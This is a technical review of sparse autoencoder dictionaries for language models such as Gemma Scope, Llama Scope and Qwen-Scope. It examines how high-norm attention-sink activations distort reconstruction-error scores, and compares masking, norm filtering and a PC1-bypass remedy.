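OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries show the same upward trend, possibly because they use a fixed number of active features. That can't fully explain the trend here, because a JumpReLU dictionary can activate more features for a token that needs them. But the sparsity penalty still increases with each extra feature, so a token with more content may well still have more error.

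About 90% of the positions in a 1,024-token sequence come after the hundredth, so a published average for an attention SAE comes almost entirely from the plateau. On a fifteen-word prompt, the squared error at attention and residual-stream sites should be lower than that average. For MLP outputs it should be slightly higher, because the loss peaks around those positions. It is less clear whether the *relative* error is also lower on short prompts, because the plotted loss isn't divided by the variance at each position, and activations near the start of a text may vary less.

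### How much one direction still dominates after masking

Delisle and Tan independently tested the released weights in 2026. They scored 24 dictionaries from Gemma Scope, 12 from Gemma Scope 2, and six from Llama Scope on Wikipedia text in 128-token contexts, and they also excluded start, end, and padding tokens. If massive activations occurred only at those tokens, content FVU should be almost the same as total FVU.

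Content FVU is typically close to total FVU in two of the collections, with a median ratio of content to total FVU of 1.05 for Gemma Scope and 1.02 for Llama Scope. The median ratio for Gemma Scope 2 is 2.1.

The ratio says something about the activations as well as about the dictionary. The PC1 term in total FVU can't be negative, so the total is at least $(1-w_1)$ times content FVU, where $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance. Rearranging gives

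$$w_1 \ge 1 - \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{total}}}{\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{content}}}$$

This gives a minimum for PC1's share among the tokens left after masking, without assuming anything about how well the dictionary reconstructs PC1. The last column below shows that minimum for some of Delisle and Tan's measurements.

| Model and layer | Features in dictionary | Average active | Total FVU | Content FVU | PC1 share, at least |
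|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 32k | 32 | 37.1% | 37.8% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 64k | 74 | 17.7% | 22.0% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 9 | 128k | 49 | 17.3% | 18.0% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | 128k | 58 | 17.5% | 27.2% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 7 | 16k | 58 | 6.1% | 13.0% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 13 | 16k | 61 | 12.4% | 27.4% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 1B, layer 22 | 16k | 62 | 20.0% | 27.3% | 26% |

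The median ratio for Gemma Scope is low, but the ratio is higher in the middle layers. It is 1.25 at layer 12 of the 2B model and 1.56 at layer 21 of the 9B model. People are likely to look at these depths first. Lieberum and colleagues use layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model for their main comparison of sparsity and fidelity.

Two pairs of rows show that total FVU can be misleading even after masking. In Gemma 2 9B, the dictionaries for layers 9 and 21 have nearly the same total (17.3% and 17.5%), but the layer-21 dictionary misses about 1.5 times as much of the content, with slightly more active features. In Gemma 3 1B, the layer-13 dictionary has a much lower total than the layer-22 dictionary (12.4% against 20.0%), but their content errors are practically equal.

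The same effect makes Gemma Scope 2 look like a bigger improvement over Gemma Scope than these numbers support. Gemma Scope's 16k dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B have total FVUs of 24.5% with 42 active features and 20.6% with 82. The 16k Gemma Scope 2 dictionary for layer 13 of Gemma 3 1B has a total FVU of 12.4% with 61 active features, a little over half of what the older pair would predict. But its content FVU is 27.4%, which lies between the older pair's 30.5% and 25.7%. The models differ, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two releases, but most of the apparent gain is in reconstructing a single direction.

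The ratio hardly changes between dictionaries at the same layer. All four dictionaries tested at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B have a ratio of 1.246, although they differ in size and sparsity. The gap between the two scores therefore comes mainly from the model's activations and the choice of mask, and a bigger dictionary won't remove it.

### Why the mask works better on Gemma 2 than on Gemma 3

In Gemma 2, the massive activations depend on the start token. *House of Cards* (2024) found that a start token in first position produces values more than ten times those of other tokens in certain coordinates, but not when it appears in the middle or at the end of the text. Without a start token, the model showed neither massive activations nor an attention sink. Masking the start token should therefore exclude nearly all of Gemma 2's extreme values. In Delisle and Tan's measurements on Gemma 2 2B, PC1's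 share falls from 76.5% to 14.9% when special tokens are excluded.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* compared both generations with and without the start token and found that Gemma 3 behaves differently. In its 1B, 4B and 12B versions, the massive activations persisted without the start token, though they were much smaller. These models can therefore produce massive activations at tokens that an identity mask would keep.

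Such tokens may supply the 55% in the table, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The comparison removed the start token from the input, whereas masking leaves it in the input and excludes it from the score. With the start token present, other tokens might not become sinks. PC1 could also be large because ordinary tokens differ from one another along a single direction, with no outliers involved. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing which tokens contribute the variance along PC1, which Delisle and Tan don't report for Gemma 3.

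Their test also covers only the second-smallest of the five Gemma 3 models, on texts much shorter than the 1,024 tokens that McDougall and colleagues used. If the remaining outliers are near the beginning of a text, longer contexts would reduce their share of the variance and lower the ratio. Delisle and Tan also measured only reconstruction for the released dictionaries, not splice cost, so their test doesn't show what happens when the start token is replaced.

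### The case for masking, and its limits

The start token is useless for studying how a model processes a sentence, because it is the same symbol before every text. Any feature active on it would reflect how the tokenizer formats text.

A stronger argument for masking applies only to the start token. Because it comes first and can attend only to itself, its activation at a given layer is the same vector in every prompt, apart from rounding, so one stored vector per layer can reproduce it without a dictionary. Masking padding is even easier to justify, since the model is normally set up to ignore it. An end token's activation depends on the text before it, but when the text stops there, no later prediction uses it.

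All this supports leaving these tokens out of training and averaging. The start token still matters to the model, however. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* reports worse perplexity without it in every Gemma model tested, and Gemma's tokenizer puts one in front of every prompt by default.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) examines what the start token is for, using the first-generation Gemma 7B. Removing the token made heads spread their attention much more evenly. In one head examined closely, the token seems to let the head do almost nothing. When a head attends to a token, it copies a "value" vector computed from that token's activation. If that vector is very short, the head can put most of its attention on the token and add almost nothing to the residual stream.

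A reconstructed start token can therefore cause errors even if its key is right and no attention shifts to other tokens. If its value vector gets longer, every idle head adds the same unwanted vector to every later token. A researcher who checks only attention patterns would miss this error.

When Delisle and Tan replaced the PC1 component with its overall average at a middle layer of Gemma 2, next-token loss rose by 0.18 nats in the 2B model and 0.33 in the 9B model. Replacing it with its average at the same position raised the loss by at most 0.003 nats. The larger figures again include the edit's effect on ordinary tokens, but the small ones show that a constant for each position is good enough, as in GPT-2 and Llama. Leaving the original activation in place when splicing is a good solution for Gemma 2, provided that people report it.

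People do run these dictionaries on the start token. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, has a Gemma Scope feature at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B with the machine-written label "instances of" the start token. Another feature, at layer 25, has labels from several models. One label describes it as a detector of the start token that fires strongly there, and another is "references to legal or structured standards and their implications".

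Neither feature can have learned to detect the start token in ordinary training, because the data contained no start tokens. A more likely explanation is that encoder scores grow with vector length, and the start token's vector is far longer than any in training. A labelling model given the strongest examples would then receive mostly start tokens, which would make it hard to tell what the feature does on ordinary text. The conflicting labels at layer 25 would fit this explanation. The firing frequencies in the technical reports wouldn't help a user spot such a feature, because both teams masked special tokens when they counted.

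## Qwen-Scope and the removal of high-norm activations

Masking special tokens, as Google DeepMind did for Gemma Scope, removes outliers only if they fall on special tokens. Qwen models don't put a BOS token before the text, as Peng and colleagues note, so they have no start token to mask. In *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the SAEs that Alibaba's Qwen team released for these models in May 2026. The team identified outliers by their norm instead and removed them.

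Qwen-Scope covers seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with separate TopK SAEs for the residual stream at every layer. Each SAE allows 50 or 100 active features per token, and most have 16 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. Six of the seven are base models, which have not been trained further to act as assistants.

### The filter and the evaluation

Deng and colleagues dropped activations with extremely large norms from the training data "to stabilize the reconstruction objective", but they don't state the cutoff. They found these outliers most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token of a text. They credit the method to dictionary_learning, an open-source library for training SAEs.

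There is a good reason to remove high-norm activations. Later measurements by Delisle and Tan imply that at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, an outlier's squared distance from the mean is about 13,000 times that of an ordinary token. One such token can therefore contribute as much to a squared-error loss as a hundred texts of 128 tokens each.

Deng and colleagues report neither the reconstruction error nor the increase in the model's loss when the SAEs' reconstructions replace its activations. They say that almost all of the SAEs have a negligible number of dead features (features that never fire), but this doesn't measure the error on any kind of token. The rest of their evidence comes from applications, most of which wouldn't reveal a badly reconstructed outlier.

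In steering, for example, they push the model toward a behaviour by adding a multiple of one feature's direction $d$ to the original activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Qwen-Scope never feeds the reconstruction back into the model, so reconstruction error can't affect the model's output. When Qwen-Scope compares benchmarks by the features each one activates, it reads features only at the last token of each prompt, which will rarely be an outlier.

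Qwen-Scope's toxicity classifier reads every token. For each feature, Qwen-Scope compares the share of toxic texts in which it fires at least once with the same share for clean texts, and keeps the features with the largest difference. The classifier then labels a text toxic if any of these features fires at any token. A first token that is an outlier has nearly the same vector in every text, so its sparse code is probably nearly the same too. The 50 or 100 features in that code would then fire in every text, and the difference would be zero, so this method could never select them, even if they tracked toxicity perfectly on ordinary tokens.

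That would mean losing at most 100 of the 32,000 or more features at a layer. The classifier's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) is above 0.90 in English, but it could score that high no matter how badly the SAE reconstructs the first token.

### Three cutoffs tested on Qwen3-8B-Base

Delisle and Tan scored six of the released SAEs on Wikipedia text in 128-token contexts. Since they didn't know the cutoff, they tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. They applied each cutoff to both the test tokens and the separate calibration sample. The table gives their results for the SAEs with 50 active features.

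| Layer | Tokens scored | Tokens dropped | PC1 share | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | All | 0% | 99.7% | 102% | 17,843% |
| 7 | Below any of the three cutoffs | 0.80% | 2.9% | 24.0% | 24.7% |
| 18 | All | 0% | 99.1% | 22.5% | 2,077% |
| 18 | Below any of the three cutoffs | 0.82% | 2.5% | 32.9% | 33.7% |
| 30 | All | 0% | 75.0% | 7.4% | 29.5% |
| 30 | Below 10 times the median | 0.82% | 8.0% | 28.3% | 30.8% |
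| 30 | Below 20 times the median | 0.00% | 74.9% | 7.4% | 29.5% |

One token in 128 is 0.78%, so the filter drops about one token per context. That fits the Qwen team's remark that the outliers are mostly first tokens.

At layer 7, total FVU is 24% without the outliers and 102% with them, which is slightly worse than always predicting the mean. The SAE reconstructs ordinary tokens decently but fails on outliers. It misses about half of the variance along PC1 and adds an error of about the same size in the other directions. The true vectors have very little variance in those directions, so content FVU, which measures the error there relative to that variance, reaches 17,843%.

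The likely cause is again that encoder scores grow with vector length. Outliers at this layer lie roughly 200 times farther from the mean than ordinary tokens, so features that point only partly along the outlier direction would get very large values, and the decoder would also add those features' components in other directions. Allowing 100 active features raises total FVU on all tokens to 110%, although it lowers FVU on ordinary tokens from 24.0% to 20.8%.

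At layer 18, dropping the outliers raises total FVU from 22.5% to 32.9%. Ordinary tokens account for only about 1% of the variance, so their errors contribute about 0.3 of the 22.5 percentage points. Nearly all of the unfiltered score therefore reflects how well the SAE reconstructs the outliers, which are less than 1% of the tokens. Its average squared error on an outlier is roughly 8,000 times as large as on an ordinary token, but it reconstructs outliers somewhat better relative to their size, which makes the SAE as a whole look better than it is.

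Including the outliers changes which SAE looks best. On all tokens, the layer 30 SAE has the lowest total FVU and the layer 7 SAE has by far the highest. On ordinary tokens alone, the layer 7 SAE has the lowest and the layer 18 SAE has the highest.

Delisle and Tan didn't measure the effect of splicing in these SAEs' reconstructions, so we don't know how the errors would affect Qwen3-8B's predictions. The PC1 edit badly harmed Qwen-2.5-7B, so a 50% error along the same kind of direction at layer 7 could plausibly be very harmful too if the reconstructions were spliced in at every token.

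### What the missing cutoff hides

The exact cutoff hardly matters at layers 7 and 18. All three cutoffs drop the same share of tokens and give the same scores, so few if any tokens have norms between 5 and 20 times the median. A user can therefore make a good guess at which tokens the Qwen team left out at these layers.

At layer 30, by contrast, nearly all the outliers have norms between 10 and 20 times the median, so a cutoff of 10 removes them and a cutoff of 20 keeps them. The ratio of outlier norm to median norm probably shrinks with depth because each block lengthens the ordinary vectors while the massive activations stay about the same. If so, a single multiple applied at every layer will catch the outliers in early and middle layers but start to miss them in later ones.

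At layer 30, the SAE with 50 active features misses only about 0.02% of the variance along PC1, compared with about 4% at layer 18 and 50% at layer 7. An SAE that had never trained on the outliers would be unlikely to miss so little, so the training data for layer 30 probably included them. If the team used the same multiple of the median for all layers, that multiple was probably higher than 10.

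That is only an inference. The team could have used a fixed norm, a multiple of the average, or a different cutoff for each layer, and the SAE might generalize better to outliers that are only 10 to 20 times too long. "Ten times the median" is also ambiguous, because Delisle and Tan measured the length of the raw activation in this test but the distance from the mean when they filtered training data for their own SAEs.

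This uncertainty affects one of Qwen-Scope's own applications. To write new safety training data for Qwen3-8B, Deng and colleagues look for safety-related features at layer 30 that no example in a starting set activates, then generate examples that activate them. They count a feature as covered if it fires at any token of any example. If the filter removed first tokens at this layer, those tokens' codes may contain arbitrary features, which the method would wrongly count as covered from the start. If the filter kept them, the codes more likely contain features that the SAE learned for outliers, and the effect on coverage is small.

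Users also can't work out how much data the filter removed, because the training text is the company's own and the published description doesn't give the share of tokens dropped for any of the seven models. Six of the models also have no outside test like Delisle and Tan's. Nobody outside the company can therefore train an equivalent SAE or say for certain whether a given high-norm token was in the training data. Users can run the SAE on their own prompts and calculate the error for each token, which shows where the reconstruction fails but not why.

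### Dropping by position, by identity or by norm

Researchers mainly exclude outliers by dropping the first position, special tokens, or any activation whose norm exceeds a threshold. Some of Delisle and Tan's figures for dropping the first position appeared earlier. The table below adds their figures for dropping special tokens, along with two more models.

| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | Position zero dropped | Special tokens dropped too |
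|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

These results are for texts of up to 128 tokens. Raising the limit to 512 changed them little, but the texts averaged only about 100 tokens even then, so the comparison hardly tests longer prompts.

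**Position.** Excluding the first position suits GPT-2, and Llama when BOS is present. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it barely changes PC1's share of the variance, which remains close to 100%. But PC1's variance falls from about 770 times that of all other directions combined to about 310 times, so the first position accounts for more than half of the outlier variance.

A few missed outliers are enough to cause this. Delisle and Tan's test of Qwen3-8B used up to 100,000 tokens, or about 780 contexts, and the filter dropped about 820 tokens at layer 18. Suppose that dropping every first token left 20 outliers behind. Each outlier contributes as much variance as 13,000 ordinary tokens, so those 20 would still supply more than 70% of the total. Dropping tokens by position can therefore remove 97% of the outliers and leave the score almost as distorted as before.

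*BrainPatch*, a small project that trained an SAE on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, used the position rule. It dropped the first token, which had a norm of 11,052 at layer 18 against an average of about 70, because that token would have dominated the scaling of the inputs. If this model also has outliers at later positions, as the 7B version does, the rule does not remove them.

Text preparation can also put outliers at later positions. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment in which preventing a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens was enough to turn it into a sink. Some training pipelines pack several documents into one sequence and block attention between them. Each document's first token then can't attend to earlier tokens either, and a rule that drops only position zero would remove just one of these first tokens.

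In the table, only Gemma-2-2B gains anything from dropping special tokens as well. Delisle and Tan don't name these tokens, which are almost certainly BOS. The measurements already exclude padding, and when Delisle and Tan ran the model without adding BOS, PC1's share was about 9% whichever tokens they dropped.

This seems odd, because BOS comes first and dropping position zero should have removed it. Padding is probably the reason. Position zero in this test is the first slot in the array, and if the padding came before the text, BOS would be in that slot only for texts that filled the whole array. The results fit this explanation well. With a limit of 128 tokens, which cut off some of the texts, dropping position zero lowered the share from 76.5% to 66.7%. With a limit of 512, which few if any of the texts would have reached, the share stayed at 70.8%.

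Delisle and Tan say they put padding after the text in their SAE training data, so this remains a conjecture about one measurement. If it is right, dropping the first non-padding token would work for Gemma 2 as it does for Llama. Dropping BOS by its identity is still safer, because it works wherever the padding is.

A norm filter can be applied without knowing where the outliers are, so it is the natural choice for Qwen models, and probably for Pythia and for Llama without BOS. The Qwen3-8B test supports it most directly, since PC1's share at layer 18 fell from 99.1% to 2.5%. The cutoff should suit the layer, and the simplest way to choose it is to plot the norms and look for the gap.

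If tokens are filtered by norm for scoring, the mean must also be computed from filtered tokens. Delisle and Tan scored their own Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs on tokens that passed a norm filter, but measured variance around the mean of the unfiltered training data. Total FVU was 1.4% and content FVU was 27.8%, which implies that PC1 still accounted for at least 95% of the variance even though the filter had removed the outliers.

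The old mean is probably the cause. Suppose that 2% of tokens lie 200 units away from the rest along one direction, while an ordinary token typically lies 1 unit from the ordinary tokens' average. The outliers then shift the overall mean 4 units toward them. Measured from that mean, each ordinary token has a squared deviation of 16 along the outlier direction and about 1 in all other directions combined. About 94% of the ordinary tokens' measured variance therefore lies along that one direction, and an SAE's score improves when it reproduces this constant offset. When Delisle and Tan also filtered the calibration sample in their test of the Qwen-Scope SAEs, total and content FVU were nearly equal at layers 7 and 18.

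## Training with and without high-norm tokens in four models

The released dictionaries differ in model, size, training text and architecture as well as in which tokens their makers left out, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of leaving out outliers. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with 64 active features on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B, once on all tokens and once without high-norm tokens, keeping everything else the same. To remove those tokens, they dropped any activation whose distance from the mean was more than ten times the median distance.

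They then ran both kinds of dictionary on every token of 64 held-out texts, including the outliers. So the experiment excludes outliers from training but includes them in replacement and averaging. The released collections have no published score for this combination.

### Errors on all tokens

The all-tokens rows show results for the same unscaled dictionaries as in the earlier scaling test. As before, the values are averages over three training runs, and the loss is measured with the model running on reconstructions.

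| Model | Training data | Total FVU | Content FVU | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | All tokens | 0.43% | 13.7% | 4.114 |
| GPT-2 | Filtered | 353% | 7,687% | 5.320 |
| Pythia-1.4B | All tokens | 0.91% | 22.1% | 3.196 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Filtered | 8.0% | 185% | 3.504 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | All tokens | 0.04% | 32.3% | 2.505 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Filtered | 31.5% | 25,329% | 2.866 |
| Gemma-2-2B | All tokens | 4.4% | 19.8% | 3.042 |
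| Gemma-2-2B | Filtered | 644% | 2,427% | 3.769 |

Training without high-norm tokens makes total FVU about 800 times higher in GPT-2 and Qwen, 150 times higher in Gemma and 9 times higher in Pythia. In GPT-2, the typical error on an outlier is nearly twice the outlier's distance from the mean, so always predicting the mean would do much better.

The loss rises by 1.21 nats in GPT-2, which more than triples perplexity. It rises by 0.73 nats in Gemma, 0.36 in Qwen and 0.31 in Pythia.

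Most of GPT-2's extra loss must come from predictions at tokens other than the outlier. The texts averaged about 70 tokens, with roughly one outlier per text in GPT-2. For the prediction at that one token to raise the average loss by 1.21 nats, its loss would have to rise by more than 80 nats, but a uniform guess over GPT-2's vocabulary has a loss of only about 11 nats. This is good evidence that a badly reconstructed sink harms predictions in the rest of the text.

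Content FVU poorly predicts how much the loss rises. It is highest by far in Qwen, where the loss rises less than a third as much as in GPT-2. Total FVU ranks the models more accurately, although it still places Gemma above GPT-2. This is probably because later blocks normalize each vector before using it, so the effect of an error on an outlier depends on the error's size relative to the outlier's full length. Content FVU instead divides the error by the small amount of variance outside PC1.

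When total FVU is split into a PC1 part and a content part, the filtered dictionaries have an error along PC1 of about 112% of the variance in GPT-2 and 133% in Gemma, but only about 0.4% in Pythia and Qwen. Qwen's filtered dictionary therefore gets the sink's main component nearly right but adds a large error in other directions. That would explain why Qwen's loss rises by only 0.36 nats with this dictionary, whereas it rose by almost 6 nats when the PC1 component was replaced with its overall average.

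It is less clear why two of the dictionaries can extrapolate along PC1 and the other two can't. Perhaps the filtered Qwen and Pythia data still contained some tokens with moderately large PC1 components, just under the cutoff. In GPT-2 and Gemma, almost all the outliers are at the start of the text, and the filter may have left no such tokens for the dictionaries to learn from.

In those two models, the filtered dictionary does more harm than replacing PC1 with its overall average, which raised their loss by only 0.80 and 0.18 nats, though on a different set of texts. A sink that points in the wrong direction apparently disrupts the later blocks more than a missing one does.

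The Gemma result is also relevant to Gemma Scope, which never trained on the start token. Gemma Scope's mask removes nearly the same tokens from Gemma 2 as a norm filter does, so its dictionaries may fail in the same way when someone splices them in at every position. But they use JumpReLU and far more features, and the loss curves by position that Lieberum and colleagues published weakly suggest that they don't fail as drastically.

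### Errors on ordinary tokens

Filtering outliers from training may still be worthwhile for someone who never runs the dictionary on them, if it improves the dictionary on other tokens. To test whether it does, Delisle and Tan scored the same dictionaries on only the tokens below the cutoff, about 4,500 per model.

| Model | Total FVU, trained on all | Total FVU, filtered | Content FVU, trained on all | Content FVU, filtered | Change in content error |
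|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 9.4% | 9.3% | 13.6% | 13.4% | −1.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 12.9% | 12.8% | 22.9% | 22.8% | −0.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.4% | 1.7% | 27.8% | 34.3% | +23% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 17.4% | 17.2% | 19.8% | 19.5% | −1.4% |

Excluding high-norm tokens from training has a tiny benefit in three models and makes results clearly worse in Qwen. This is surprising if one thinks that outliers dominate the training loss and leave too little capacity for everything else.

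Excluding high-norm tokens from training could free little capacity in the GPT-2 and Pythia dictionaries. On an ordinary token, only about three of the 64 active features in GPT-2's standard dictionary point even partly along PC1, and only about one does in Pythia's. Outliers take up almost the whole code on their own tokens, but a TopK dictionary gives every token its own 64 slots, so neighbouring tokens don't lose any. The outliers do occupy some features permanently. Across Delisle and Tan's models, 38 to 106 features, about 1% of those in use, together reconstruct PC1.

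In Qwen, by contrast, the error rose by 23% with filtering, far more than the variation between training runs, which is about 3% for the standard dictionary. The increase is unexpected because about 27 of the 64 features active per ordinary token in the standard dictionary point partly along PC1, and filtering should have freed many of them.

The unfiltered mean distorted the scores of these dictionaries, and it may also be part of the problem in training. In Qwen, subtracting that mean leaves an ordinary token with an offset along PC1 more than four times as long as the rest of its vector. If training still subtracts the unfiltered mean after filtering, the dictionary has to use features to represent this offset.

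The decoder's bias could absorb only a small part of the constant offset in Qwen. The bias starts at zero, and with Delisle and Tan's settings each coordinate can move by only about 6 units over the training run. Their error figures imply an offset of nearly 300 units, probably concentrated in a few coordinates.

This account explains why filtering might fail to help Qwen, but not why filtering makes the dictionary worse, since the same offset affects the standard dictionary too. Recomputing the mean after filtering would be an easy test.

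### How far the experiment generalizes

These results all come from short texts, because Delisle and Tan truncated each Wikipedia entry to 128 tokens. They took activations from one middle layer of each model and tried only one cutoff in training. Their dictionaries have four times as many features as the activation has coordinates and were trained on five million tokens, a small number by current standards.

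In longer texts the outliers would be a smaller share of the tokens, so total FVU on all tokens would probably be lower. There is no reason to expect splice cost to fall too, because later tokens keep attending to the sink however long the text is. At other layers the filter may not matter at all. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounts for 94% of the variance at layer 3 and 93% at layer 12, but only 11% at the last layer.

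The work is a single preprint, and nobody seems to have independently replicated the filtering experiment yet. The closest thing to a replication is the Qwen-Scope dictionary for layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, whose makers also filtered by norm and which also fails badly on outliers. But Delisle and Tan made that measurement too, and nobody trained an unfiltered version for comparison. Delisle and Tan have released their code and dictionaries, so a replication with longer texts and more layers would take fairly little effort.

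The central result is unlikely to be overturned, though, because the effect on reconstruction is at least ninefold in every model and follows from how the encoder works. The 23% penalty for Qwen's ordinary tokens is much less certain, because it appears in only one model and has no good explanation.

### What keeping the outliers conceals

Training on all tokens avoids the failure, but then the usual score barely measures how well the dictionary reconstructs ordinary tokens. Delisle and Tan measured this on 200,000 test tokens for standard dictionaries on nine models.

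| Model | PC1 share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.0% | 11.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.0% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.3% | 28.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

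The Qwen dictionary has by far the lowest total FVU of the nine, and the Gemma-2-9B dictionary has the highest. However, the Qwen dictionary also has the highest content FVU. It explains 99.96% of the total variance but leaves a third of the content variance unexplained.

As a baseline, Delisle and Tan used principal component analysis, which uses the directions of greatest variance instead of learned features. Using the best 64 components for each token, the baseline leaves 36% of the content unexplained in GPT-2, while the SAE leaves 14%. In Qwen, on the same data, the baseline leaves 47% and the SAE leaves 32%. Qwen's SAE therefore beats the baseline by much less than GPT-2's does.

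Content FVU also reflects error on outliers, because they have content too. In Qwen, high-norm tokens are 1.9% of the text but produce about a quarter of the squared error outside PC1. This is one reason to report scores for outliers and ordinary tokens separately, even after removing PC1.

### Moving the outliers into registers

Content FVU is arguably artificial because it discards a direction that the model uses. The vision transformer DINOv2 offers a way to check it without discarding anything. DINOv2 cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. It also has a few high-norm tokens, often on patches of plain background, which it seems to use for internal computation.

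Registers are extra tokens that give the model another place to keep this information. One version of DINOv2 was trained with four registers. Researchers can also add a register to the original model after training by finding the MLP neurons that produce the high norms and sending their output to the new token. Delisle and Tan tried both, and trained SAEs only on the image patches, leaving out the registers.

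| Version of DINOv2 | PC1 share | Longest patch, relative to median | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 57 | 1.3% | 34.3% |
| Register added, 2 neurons redirected | 75.7% | 19 | 8.5% | 34.9% |
| Register added, 50 neurons redirected | 4.0% | 2.3 | 41.5% | 42.9% |
| Trained with registers | 4.0% | 1.7 | 42.8% | 44.1% |

Total FVU rises from 1.3% to about 42% once the outliers have moved out of the patches. The original score was low because the average included the outliers, and content FVU was a far better measure of how well the dictionary reconstructed the other patches.

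The second row is perhaps the most convincing. Redirecting two neurons makes total FVU more than six times as high but hardly changes content FVU. With 50 neurons, content FVU rises by a quarter as well, so the match isn't perfect. The outlier patches may have contained variance outside PC1 that was easy to reconstruct, or the intervention may have changed the ordinary patches. The dictionaries were trained on only 512 images, and the comparison doesn't include the effect on the vision model's output.

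### Restoring the outliers by hand

Leaving outliers out of training would still be defensible if they were constant, because a researcher could then store them and put them back whenever the model runs on reconstructions.

Delisle and Tan's PC1 edit tests whether the outliers are constants tied to a position. If they are, setting PC1 to its average at that position should do no harm. The full results cover eight models.

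| Model | Unedited loss | Overall average | Average at that position | Share of damage remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | 4.728 | 3.933 | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.004 | 3.188 | 3.007 | 2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.759 | 3.089 | 2.761 | 1% |
| Pythia-160M | 3.975 | 4.198 | 4.054 | 35% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.149 | 3.694 | 3.292 | 26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.968 | 3.379 | 3.271 | 74% |
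| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 | 32% |

The last column shows the increase in loss with the position's average divided by the increase with the overall average. The argument holds up very well for GPT-2, Llama and Gemma 2. It fails for Qwen, where the loss still rises by 1.86 nats, and for all three Pythia models. In Pythia-6.9B, using the position's average instead of the overall average reduces the increase in loss by only about a quarter.

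Qwen's outliers may still all be the same size. Suppose that 2% of texts have an outlier at the seventh token, always with a PC1 component of 10,000, and that the component is near zero in the rest. The average at that position is 200, so the edit shrinks every outlier from 10,000 to 200 and raises the component of every ordinary seventh token to 200. A constant still describes the outliers well, but the edit would have to locate them in each text. A rule that first detected high-norm tokens and then set their PC1 component to the constant might work for Qwen.

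Even where the edit is harmless, it restores only one number per token, and the rest of the outlier's vector stays intact during the test. This hardly matters for Llama and Gemma, because one stored vector can reproduce the whole start token. GPT-2 normally has no start token in these texts, so a stored vector would erase the first word.

Qwen's outliers also contain structure that a constant would miss. Outside PC1, the standard dictionary's squared error is about 18 times as large on a high-norm token as on an ordinary one. A dictionary trained without PC1 cuts that error by 88%, so a dictionary can learn much of this structure when PC1 is removed.

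### Carrying PC1 around the dictionary

Delisle and Tan's own remedy, PC1 bypass, uses this fact. It keeps all tokens in training and removes one direction instead. Let $v_1$ be the unit vector along PC1. For each activation, they compute its component along that direction,

$$c = v_1^\top(x-\mu)$$

and train the SAE on what is left, $x-\mu-c\,v_1$. When the model runs on reconstructions, they add the true component back:

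$$\hat{x} = \mu + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + Dz + c\,v_1$$

$c$ comes from the token itself rather than from an average for each position, so the method doesn't require the outliers' locations. The sink keeps its main component exactly, and the dictionary never has to represent it.

Content error falls in all nine models, by 33.9% in Qwen, 4.9% in Llama and between 0.8% and 2.2% in the others. Splice cost falls by 44% in Qwen (from 0.115 to 0.065 nats) and by 0.6% to 11% in the others.

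Bypass uses 64 features plus $c$, so part of the gain could come from the extra number. When Delisle and Tan cut it to 63 features plus $c$, Qwen kept 99% of its improvement in content error and three other models kept 68% to 80%. GPT-2's lower splice cost looks less robust. It was 8% lower with bypass in one training run, but in the three-run comparison on 64 texts the losses were practically identical, and bypass with 63 features was very slightly worse.

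On ordinary tokens alone, bypass with 63 features lowers content error by 1.3% in GPT-2, 0.6% in Pythia-1.4B, 1.2% in Gemma-2-2B and 15% in Qwen. The benefit is substantial in Qwen and small in the other three models, where it is about the same as the benefit of norm filtering. Bypass also avoids the failures on outliers, so there seems to be little reason to prefer filtering if the dictionary will ever have to run on a whole prompt.

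Whitening rescales the activations so that no direction has much more variance than the others. In Qwen it does about as well on content, lowering the error by 39%, but it makes total FVU 2.4 times as high because PC1 no longer gets special weight. In GPT-2 it lowers content error slightly but raises the spliced loss from 4.114 to 4.136.

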